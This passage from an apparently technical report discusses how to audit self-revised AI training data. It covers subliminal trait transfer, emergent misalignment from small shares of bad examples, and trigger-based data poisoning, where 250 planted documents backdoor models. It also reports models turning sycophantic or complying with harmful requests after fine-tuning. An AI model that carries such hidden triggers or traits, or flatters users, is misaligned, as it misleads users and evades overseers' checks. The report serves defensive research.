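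Developers can also compare how likely the reviser is to write each piece of text with and without its instructions. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, did this for prompts that gave the teacher a favourite colour, city, animal or tree. Traits that shifted the teacher's output in similar ways tended to transfer to each other, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.72 across twelve settings. This helps a developer who already has a list of candidate traits, but it doesn't produce the list.

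### Training a small model first

Developers can fine-tune a small model on the accepted pool and see how its behaviour changes before committing to the full training run. They should train a second copy on the unrevised answers to the same prompts, so that any difference between the two comes from the revision and the filter. In the workplace dispute example, the first copy would advise settling more often than the second, and the developers would notice if they asked both copies about such disputes.

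A test on a small model can easily miss subliminal learning. If the small model has a different initialisation from the final model, a trait that would transfer to the final model may not transfer to the small one. A pilot on part of the data can also miss it, since full fine-tuning needed a large dataset to transfer the preference in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

Their results suggest a cheaper and more sensitive pilot: training a low-rank adapter on the same base model that the developers will use in the final run. Relying on one rank would still be unwise. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that transfer increased with rank when the student learned an animal preference from selected pairs of ordinary answers. More complex traits may also need higher ranks, but Feng and colleagues have only preliminary results on those. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect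 varied more with the random seed for generating the data than with the seed for training, so a clean pilot on one batch of revisions is weak evidence about the next.

### Testing the fine-tuned model

A test of the final model covers its actual initialisation, data and training method, and nobody has to find the fault in the data. Kutasov and colleagues' honeypots revealed the difference between two datasets that had passed the same filter. But a test reveals only the behaviour it elicits, and several 2026 results show how narrow a test can be.

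The wording of the question can hide a trait. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", the model's own name, yet they mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. A test may also look for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong found that in 678 of 900 evaluations, a student's preference for some other trait increased more than its preference for the teacher's. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

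Even the right question may miss a preference if it is asked too early in training. In one training run in *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the student almost never named cats during the first thousand training steps, although the probability it assigned to "cat" was rising the whole time. The usual way of generating answers leaves out the least likely words, so the preference didn't appear in the answers until it was strong. Developers who have access to a model's probabilities should therefore compare both its probabilities and its answers before and after fine-tuning.

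Researchers can also look for traits in how training changed the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a student's trait from its adapter and the original model, without the training data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, don't need to know which traits to look for. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the weight changes. Each task changes the weights differently, but a trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should change them in much the same way each time.

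Their method in effect divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across the datasets. Suppose the changes in one direction average 10 with a variance of 25, and those in another average 1 with a variance of 0.01. The ratios are 0.4 and 100, so the method picks the second direction, where the change is smaller but more consistent. The researchers then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts to talk about. With seven new kinds of task, they recovered the teacher's favourite animal and could remove the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

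The method always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so people have to interpret the result. It can also miss a trait that transfers unevenly across datasets. Egan and colleagues regard this as mostly harmless, because such a trait is unlikely to show up reliably in the student. Self-revision raises a further difficulty that they don't discuss. Developers want every revision to move the model towards the same principles, so the most consistent direction may be the intended one, and an unwanted trait could be mixed in with it.

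Madl shows why a clean result from one check may not mean much. When he removed a name, such as a company's, from the training signal, the student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, roughly 2,500 times its earlier value. Scanning the finished model for unusually likely words can catch this, but it doesn't catch sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. When Madl masked the words that marked agreement and correction during training, the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Four audits missed the trait in two model families.

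For behaviour of this kind, Madl recommends controls on the teacher and the training pipeline, because no check of the finished student was reliable. Gisler and colleagues similarly suggest testing the model that generates the data. In self-revision, developers can test the reviser directly, using the same principles and critique instructions it receives when writing revisions. This can reveal sycophancy or a slant before training starts, but only if the developers think to test for it.

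## How rare a bad example can be and still matter

The number of examples humans need to review depends mostly on the lowest rate of bad examples the audit must be able to detect. Developers therefore need to know how few bad examples can change the behaviour of a model trained on them.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the effect of rare bad examples depends on what is wrong with them. Vague, padded or slightly inaccurate revisions probably do little damage if they make up a few per cent of a training pool. Plainly harmful or wrong examples can do more damage, because a model may generalise from them to unrelated situations. Even a small number of examples may be enough to matter if they share a consistent pattern tied to a feature of the prompt that the model can recognise, such as a topic, phrase or format.

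The good examples in the pool help explain the difference. Suppose 2% of the answers about home repairs are too vague. For every vague answer, the model also trains on 49 clear answers to similar questions, which pull it towards clarity. But if a filter passes only poor answers about one drug, the pool contains no good answers about that drug to correct them, however large it is.

### Mediocre and noisy revisions

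The case for tolerating some noise rests more on this reasoning than on experiments. The most relevant experiment tested wrong answers, not mediocre ones. Ouyang, T and Jin (*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions about code, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The rest were either obviously or subtly wrong. They ran each of 35 combinations three times, for 105 training runs.

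The paper's accounts of the result conflict. In the results section, the effect of 10% to 25% wrong examples is insignificant for both accuracy and moral behaviour. In the abstract, the same amounts sharply reduce accuracy but don't affect moral behaviour, and in the conclusion, both drop dramatically at 10%. The paper also mentions a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers, but the original model gave only one dangerous answer to 400 test questions, so the rise may involve few answers.

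Their more specific findings suggest that models can tolerate many wrong examples. In finance, health and law, moral behaviour got noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and for code it didn't change at all. But the smallest share of wrong examples they tested was 10%, and a test of 100 questions per subject can't reliably detect a drop in accuracy of two or three percentage points.

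A tolerance of several per cent is therefore plausible for mediocre revisions, but nobody has established it. The drawback is that a model that fits its data well will probably give mediocre answers about as often as they appear in the data. A developer who accepts this can use a modest plan, such as the 226-review plan, which usually distinguishes pools with 2% bad revisions from pools with 5%.

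### Harmful and wrong examples

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it means that flawed training examples can cause harm well outside the subject they cover.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a dataset has to be bad to cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed either secure and insecure code or correct and subtly wrong health advice, then scored its answers to 44 test questions. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it took 75% insecure examples to produce a mild effect.

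Wang and colleagues warned that 25% is not a lower bound, because earlier attacks had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a feature that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. The questions may not be sensitive enough, or a model's internal activity can change this much without affecting its behaviour.

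In their comparison, models trained entirely on subtly wrong advice were slightly more misaligned than models trained on obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for auditors because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

The wording of the test can matter more than the share of bad examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, with insecure code making up 0% to 100% of the examples. They asked the models eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

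| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, with coding cue | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, with coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the cue, some misalignment appeared when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data. GPT-4o's misalignment rate hardly rose between 20% and 90%, so most of the effect was already present at 20%.

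Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment at 75% insecure code without any such cue. The discrepancy may come from the good examples, which in their mixtures were also code, so topic didn't distinguish good examples from bad. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with good chat examples, so the model could learn to misbehave only around code.

Harmful examples can also do more direct damage by making a model stop refusing harmful requests. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples, repeating the set 20 times. The models complied with 0.3% to 8.7% of harmful requests before the training and about 97% after it. The paper also gives a summary figure of about 97% compliance for unprotected models across experiments where 1% to 100% of the examples were harmful. If that figure holds near the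 bottom of the range, 1% is already too much, but one figure for the whole range doesn't show where behaviour starts to change.

| Study | Model | Training data | Bad shares tested | Where behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 examples, health or code | 5%, 25%, 75% and others | 25% for health, 75% for code |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 examples, four subjects | 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% | Moral behaviour: above 75% in three subjects, never for code |
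| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Insecure code and ordinary chat | 0% to 100% | 5% with a coding cue, almost no change without one |
| Goel and colleagues | Five models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | 300 harmful examples | 100% | About 97% compliance |

Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is a general risk. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open-source models. The effect was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters and was more severe in larger models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Goel and colleagues' results with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters don't contradict these findings, because their models complied with harmful requests, which is different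 from volunteering malicious answers, and were trained for 20 passes over the same 300 examples.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended strongly on superficial features of the dataset. Wang and colleagues had reversed the misalignment with fewer than 200 correct examples, which suggests that good data later in training can repair the damage from bad data. But this kind of rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

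Tests can class a model's answers as misaligned even when its fine-tuning data contained nothing malicious. For *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on aesthetic or scatological preferences, with no malicious content. A judge model classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, about as many as an earlier study had found after training on explicitly misaligned code. A score of 5% is therefore weak evidence that bad examples caused the misalignment, unless the researchers also fine-tune a comparison model on clean data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways. They recommend measuring eight behaviours separately.

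If behaviour changed only when at least 25% of the examples were bad, 11 clean reviews would be enough to rule out that rate. A threshold of 5% would take 59. An audit that rules out 1% therefore has some margin over most of the thresholds in the table, but that margin is unreliable because these studies report very little below 5%, and the one summary that goes down to 1% is alarming.

### Patterns tied to a cue

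A cue can be ordinary. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and all other dishes were safe. They tested mixtures with 10%, 20% and 30% poisonous recipes. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed bad security advice with ordinary chat, and asking the model to explain things to a complete beginner brought out the misbehaviour.

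GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to questions unrelated to fish even with 10% poisonous recipes in its training data, although the main results list the rates on such questions as zero. *ContextLift* (2026) reproduces the overall pattern in diluted data, where a model gave misaligned answers 1.7% to 2.4% of the time without a cue and 11.5% to 22.0% with one. With 20% general safety examples added, the rates with the cue were still 7.5% to 18.3%.

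These experiments still used large shares of bad data. The best evidence about very small shares comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples to give a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and training sets that grew with model size from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

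The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, and its effects were similar across sizes. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A limit on the share of bad data would have to be below 0.00016% to exclude them at every size.

Larger models also learn from fewer examples, and this could have offset the dilution. The fine-tuning runs avoid this problem because they kept the model the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples mixed with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

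An attacker chooses a trigger that appears nowhere else, but a faulty filter produces patterns by accident, and these will usually be less consistent. The figure of 250 also comes from pretraining on documents averaging 1,680 tokens, so the number for revisions could be higher or lower. Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more examples. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the hidden behaviours. Their result mainly suggests that adding good data is a poor defence against a consistent pattern.

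If a model learns a bad pattern from a fixed number of examples, regardless of pool size, the tolerable rate of those examples falls as the pool grows. Suppose 0.05% of the revisions a filter accepts contain a particular bad pattern. A pool of 100,000 accepted revisions then contains 50 examples of it, and a pool of a million contains 500. If the model needs 250 examples to learn the pattern, it would learn it from the larger pool but not the smaller one.

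### From a number of bad revisions to a sample size

Suppose a pool of *N* revisions contains *m* bad ones and reviewers read *n* at random. Each bad revision has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, and the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

(1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ.

Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives the number of reviews that finds at least one bad revision with 95% confidence:

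*n* = *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)).

Unless *m* is very small, this is close to 3*N*/*m*, the rule of three with a rate of *m*/*N*. The table gives both figures and the time at two minutes a revision.

| Pool | Bad revisions | Share | 3*N*/*m* | Exact formula | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 300 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 1,190 | 40 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% | 12,000 | 11,910 | 400 hours |
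| 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 25,890 | 860 hours |

Pool size matters a great deal when developers want to rule out a fixed number of bad revisions, though it didn't when they wanted to rule out a fixed rate. If a pool of 100,000 contains 250 bad revisions, a sample of 299 has a 53% chance of including at least one, but if a pool of a million contains 250, the chance is 7%. If the pool contains only one bad revision, reviewers would have to read 95% of the pool to have a 95% chance of finding it.

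These are also minimum figures, because they assume that reviewers recognise every bad revision they read. Recognising a pattern is even harder, because a sample of the minimum size will contain about three examples of it on average.

### Why cleverer sampling doesn't escape the rule

Reviewers might hope to do better by choosing each revision in light of what they have already read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that this can't help much. Their theorem concerns items that a filter has missed, such as relevant documents that a legal search left out, and it sets two requirements for an audit. If the pool contains *m* or more missed items, the audit may pass it with a probability of at most δ. If the pool contains none, the audit must pass it with a probability of at least 1 − β. Any audit that meets both requirements must, on average, inspect at least

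(1 − β − δ) *N*/*m*

items when the pool is clean.

The proof compares two pools. The first has no bad items, and an audit passes it after inspecting *T* items. The second is identical except that *m* items, chosen at random, are bad. If none of the *T* inspected items is among those *m*, every verdict is the same in both pools. So an audit that picks each item based on earlier verdicts makes the same choices, stops at the same point and passes the second pool too.

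If *m* of the *N* items in the pool are bad, each inspected item has an *m*/*N* chance of being bad, so an audit of *T* items finds a bad one with probability at most *Tm*/*N*. The audit can keep its risk of passing a bad pool low only if *T* is large enough, which gives the bound. Choosing items based on earlier verdicts doesn't help, because every verdict before the first bad item is "good".

The argument also applies to the accepted pool, because it assumes only that a pool of *N* items contains *m* bad ones and that auditors learn about an item by inspecting it. The theorem holds however many items outside the pool they inspect, so reading every rejected revision wouldn't reduce the number of accepted ones that people have to read.

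For 250 bad revisions in 100,000, with both risks at 5%, the lower bound is an average of 360 inspections, while a simple random sample needs about 1,190. Most of this gap arises because the proof simplifies by adding up each inspection's chance of finding a bad revision, which counts samples with several bad revisions more than once. With the exact chance, the same argument shows that any audit that always passes a clean pool needs at least as many inspections on average as the simple random sample. Varying the sample size at random doesn't lower this average, because each extra inspection reduces the risk by less than the one before it.

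The bound applies to audits that must work wherever the bad revisions are. Auditors who know something about where to look can do better, for example by sampling from a small stratum in which an otherwise rare fault is common.

### Measuring the threshold on filtered revisions

All of these experiments used bad examples that were written or generated on purpose, not errors that a filter made in practice. Most of the examples were worse or more uniform than what a working filter would let through. The studies also measured different behaviours with different questions, so a developer can't combine their thresholds into one limit.

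To find out how rare bad revisions can be and still matter, developers could measure how a model's behavior changes with the share of bad revisions in its training data, separately for each category of fault. They could start from an accepted pool that people have checked closely and replace known shares of it with bad revisions that a filter really accepted. Most of the work would be collecting those bad revisions, because if 1% of a pool is bad, reviewers have to read about 10,000 revisions to find 100. Revisions that the filter only just rejected are easier to collect, but their faults may be easier to spot than those in the revisions it accepted.

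An experiment could test five shares of bad examples from 0.1% to 10%, in four categories (mediocre, wrong, harmful and tied to a cue), with two pool sizes and three repetitions. That would take 120 training runs, not many more than the 105 that Ouyang and colleagues did. Each fine-tuned model would need to be tested with and without the cue, and compared with a model trained on the clean pool with answers of similar length. Developers could then use a separate limit for each category in their audits.

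Comparing the two pool sizes would show whether the share or the number of bad revisions matters. A hundred bad revisions are 1% of a pool of 10,000 and 0.1% of a pool of 100,000. If behaviour changes at the same share in both pools, reviewers can use the same sample size for a pool of any size. If it changes at the same number of bad revisions, the sample has to grow in proportion to the pool.

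## How often human reviewers are wrong

Reviewers miss some bad revisions and flag some good ones, but every sample size given so far assumes they do neither. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same assumption about their audits, in which inspecting an item reveals whether it is relevant.

Two percentages describe these mistakes. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of bad revisions that a reviewer flags, and reviewer specificity is the share of good revisions that the reviewer passes. (Both concern faults within a single revision, so perfect scores wouldn't help with harm that only the pool as a whole contains.)

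Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% reads 1,000 random revisions from the example pool, of which 1% are bad. On average, the results are as follows.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad revisions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good revisions | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The reviewer judges about 98% of the revisions correctly, yet would report a bad-acceptance rate of 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%. About 71% of the flags are false alarms, because the sample has 99 good revisions for every bad one, so wrongly flagging 2% of the good ones produces more flags than the bad ones do.

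The same reviewer would report too low a rate in a pool with many bad revisions. Misses and false alarms cancel when 9.1% of the revisions are bad, but if 30% are bad, the reviewer flags about 25%.

### Recovering the true rate

Let *p* be the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The share of revisions that the reviewer flags, *r*, combines the bad revisions caught with the good ones wrongly flagged:

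*r* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *Sp*) + (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)*p*.

Subtracting 1 − *Sp* from both sides and dividing by *Se* + *Sp* − 1 gives

*p* = (*r* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Applied to the example, it gives (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78 = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 1%.

The calculation works neatly because the example supplies the exact error rates. When the true rate is low, most flags are false alarms, and the correction subtracts one small number from another of similar size. If the auditors assume a specificity of 99%, the same 2.78% flag rate gives a corrected rate of 2.3%. If they assume 97%, the corrected rate is −0.3%, an impossible value that auditors would usually report as zero. Sensitivity matters much less here, since any assumed value from 60% to 100% keeps the corrected rate between 0.8%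 and 1.3%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the auditors read *n* revisions from the pool and have measured the reviewer on *g* revisions known to be good and *b* known to be bad. The variance of the corrected rate is about

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*g* + *p*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*b*] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

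With 1,000 reviews, a perfect reviewer would estimate the 1% rate with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. For the reviewer in the example, the standard error would be 0.67 points even if the auditors knew both error rates exactly. If the auditors had measured those rates on 500 good and 100 bad revisions, the standard error would rise to 1.04 points, and the 95% interval around the 1% estimate would run from below zero to about 3%.

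More than half of that variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Uncertainty about sensitivity adds almost nothing, because the formula multiplies it by *p*², or 0.0001. By this formula, auditors estimating a rate of 1% should use known-good revisions for about 97% of their checks on the reviewer, even though the bad revisions are the ones they care about.

### What errors do to a zero-failure plan

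A zero-failure plan doesn't correct for reviewer mistakes, so they directly affect the verdict. If a reviewer catches 80% of bad revisions, a pool with a true rate of 1% appears to have a rate of 0.8%, which raises the required sample from 299 to 373. The required sample is 498 at a sensitivity of 60% and 748 at 40%. It is about 3/(*Se* × *p*), where *Se* is the reviewer's sensitivity and *p* is the true rate of bad revisions.

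False alarms hurt this kind of plan much more. If a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of good revisions, a clean pool passes a 299-review check with probability 0.98²⁹⁹, or 0.24%. For a clean pool to pass 95% of the time, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one good revision in 5,800.

Auditors could accept a pool despite some flags, as in the plans that tolerate a few bad revisions. But the reviewer in the example flags 2% of a clean pool and 2.78% of a pool with 1% bad revisions. To tell these pools apart with a 5% risk of rejecting the first and a 5% risk of accepting the second, auditors need about 4,100 reviews and a limit of about 97 flags.

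### Checking the reviewers

Reviewing every flagged revision a second time takes much less work. In a clean pool, the reviewer in the example flags seven or eight of the 373 revisions. If someone reads those closely enough to recognise each false alarm, the clean pool passes, and a pool with 1% bad revisions still passes no more than 5% of the time.

A second reviewer with the same error rates as the first does less well. If a revision counts as bad only when both flag it, and their errors are independent, the combined specificity is 99.96% but the combined sensitivity drops to 64%. The plan then needs 467 reviews, and a clean pool passes it about 83% of the time. Re-reading only the flags can never raise the count of bad revisions, so it always favours passing the pool. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a human audit of machine-made labels in which the first two reviewers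 disagreed on six verdicts, and a third decided all six in the label's favour. Those decisions may all be correct, but they show why the third reviewer should have no stake in the pool.

Auditors can measure sensitivity by planting known bad revisions in the sample, unmarked, and counting how many the reviewers flag. They leave the planted items out when they estimate the pool's rate. If a reviewer flags 32 of 40, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with an exact 95% interval from 64% to 91%. The plan for a 1% rate would then need between 328 and 467 reviews, and a careful team would use the larger number.

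*To Err Is Human* (2025) uses both kinds of check on an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers reviewed all 316 mistakes the system flagged in 60 random papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also inserted 90 mistakes into papers, and the system found 60% of them. Reviewing the flags alone would not have shown that it missed the other 40%. The share it found ranged from 66.7% for mathematics to 53.8% for cross-references, so auditors need to plant each kind of mistake they worry about.

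Auditors can also estimate misses without planting anything, by having two people independently review a random share of the sample. Suppose each finds eight genuinely bad revisions, and six of these are the same. The second reviewer caught six of the first one's eight, which suggests a sensitivity of 75%. The two found ten bad revisions between them, but the share they reviewed probably contains about 8 × 8 / 6, or 11. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way. The method assumes that the reviewers miss things independently. If the share contains four more bad revisions with a fault that neither person would ever notice, the estimate is still 11.

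### Kappa, and why it falls when faults are rare

Most published studies report how often reviewers agree, and few report their sensitivity. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement depends on how often each person gives each verdict. If both flag half of the items at random, they agree on 50% of them. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

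Zheng and colleagues had two people review 400 random records of decisions made by AI agents. The reviewers agreed on whether the label for the type of action was right in 399 records, or 99.75%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.80. The published counts imply that one reviewer rejected three labels and the other rejected two of the same three. People who reject labels that rarely would agree by chance on 98.76% of the records, so a single disagreement was enough to lower kappa from 1 to 0.80. If each reviewer had rejected about half of the labels, one disagreement would have lowered kappa only to 0.995.

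A low kappa can therefore come from rare faults as well as from poor reviewers. The table shows two independent reviewers, each with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, at three rates of bad revisions.

| Bad revisions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 93% | 0.62 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.22 |

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, has a more extreme case. Annotators agreed on 98.12% of the labels for the variety of Arabic in each answer, but kappa was 0.419 because almost all the answers were in the standard variety. The paper therefore also reports two other measures. One of them, PABAK, calculates expected agreement as if every label were equally common.

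PABAK can be high even when reviewers agree only by chance. If two reviewers each flag 1% of revisions entirely at random, they agree on 98% of them, and PABAK is 0.96 while kappa is 0. An audit of rare faults is clearer if it reports how many revisions both reviewers flagged and how many only one did.

### How closely people agree on harm

People can agree almost perfectly when the question is clear. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators read 185 answers to harmful requests, along with the request and a written rubric. They agreed on whether the answer was unsafe in 182 of the 183 cases where both gave a definite verdict (κ = 0.963). In *SalamahBench*, annotators agreed on the safety of only 85.8% of 1,440 answers (κ = 0.714). In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two product specialists judged whether AI agents operating a phone had acted safely.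 The 95% interval for their kappa was 0.69 to 0.87 on representative cases and 0.57 to 0.91 on 40 borderline ones.

Annotators agree less when researchers choose hard cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) focuses on prompts that a strong safety classifier got wrong, and its annotators reached a kappa of 0.55 on whether the prompts were harmful. Revisions that a filter wrongly accepted are similar, so reviewers may well find them harder to judge than the average revision.

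Helpfulness is harder to judge than safety, and a revision can fail on either. In *SHARD* (2026), a model reframes its own answers for training. Three crowd workers compared the new and original answers to 50 prompts, and their kappa on which was more helpful was 0.48. Expertise and written criteria probably help reviewers agree. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.72 among three reviewers from the US Food and Drug Administration who decided which of 50 generated questions about drug labels were worth keeping.

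Even 86% agreement is low for an audit of rare faults. If two reviewers make independent mistakes and are equally likely to err on good and bad revisions, each is wrong about 8% of the time. In a pool with 1% bad revisions, each would flag between 8% and 9% of the revisions. Real error rates vary by case, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that one reviewer's raw flag count is a poor estimate of a 1% rate.

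The best-documented example of judging text against a constitution is *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added short first-person reflections, written by a model guided by a constitution, to pretraining documents. Six of them completed 120 reviews of 83 sample reflections, scoring each reflection from 1 to 5 for relevance, specificity, use of the constitution and tone, and accepting or rejecting it. They used the reviews to tune a judge model's prompt over about 50 versions. Agreement between the judge and the human reviews rose from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.55, with the same accept-or-reject verdict in about 80% of cases.

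That increase is uncertain, because the same prompt could give kappas about 0.13 apart from one run to the next, and the whole gain was 0.18. The reviewers were also still changing the guidelines and adding reviews during the tuning, and Minder and colleagues call the figures illustrative. Disagreement among people limits such a score too, because a judge can't consistently agree with people who disagree with each other. After the tuning, the researchers froze the judge and used it to choose the model that wrote reflections for 51.4 million documents. The judge had accepted 95.4% of that model's sample reflections. A judge that disagrees with people on a fifth of its verdicts can still rank models usefully, but that acceptance rate doesn't establish that about 5% of the reflections are bad.

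### Whether reviewers miss rare faults more often

Reviewers may miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target among other objects. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

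Suppose a team measures 93% sensitivity on a test set in which half the revisions are bad, then plans 321 reviews to rule out a bad-revision rate of 1%. If sensitivity drops to 70% in the real sample, a pool with 1% bad revisions will pass the audit about 10% of the time, twice the intended risk.

Missing rare targets is also hard to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted targets did no better than having two people screen each image. Planted revisions are therefore more useful for measuring reviewers' sensitivity than for raising it.

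Majority voting can increase misses when each reviewer misses more than half of the targets. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of bad revisions, the majority misses 22%, but if each misses 55%, the majority misses 57%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that when people labelled images of blood cells, combining more judgements reduced misses in almost every condition. The exception was a condition in which 10% of the images contained a target and individuals missed more than half of the targets.

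Reviewing text differs from searching an image, and there is less evidence about it. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* describes a large survey experiment and a replication that tested whether people's intuitions about news adapt to the share of it that is false. In experiments of this kind, people made more mistakes on whichever type of headline was rarer. For example, they were more likely to believe a false headline after seeing many true ones. But headlines are much shorter than revisions, and no published experiment appears to have varied the share of bad examples in a review of AI training data.

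Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people sometimes widen a category when clear examples become scarce, and that whether they widen or narrow it depends on whether they are told after each item if they were right. Reviewers in an audit rarely get such feedback, so they might start to flag harmless revisions instead of missing harmful ones. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* tests this idea on text. Participants sorted 240 written statements into mental illness or not, while the share of clear cases fell from a third to about 4% for one group. The ambiguous statements have no agreed answer, so the study can't measure misses.

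Attention probably matters whatever the material. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar weakness in people who oversee AI agents. Participants who had missed a hidden defect were often highly confident, and seeing the outcome of one round didn't correct their confidence in the next. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects just after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but a reviewer of accepted revisions may read a hundred good ones in a row, so it is sensible to keep sessions short and spread planted faults throughout the sample.

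### Knowing the filter's verdict and sharing its blind spots

Reviewers who see an automatic verdict may defer to it. Zheng and colleagues showed reviewers the machine's labels and its reasons, then asked whether to accept them, and the reviewers accepted 97.5% to 99.5%. The labels may be that accurate, but reviewers who are given a plausible explanation have to find a reason to reject it, unlike people who label the record themselves. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* and *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* describe reviews in which people could not see the automatic verdicts.

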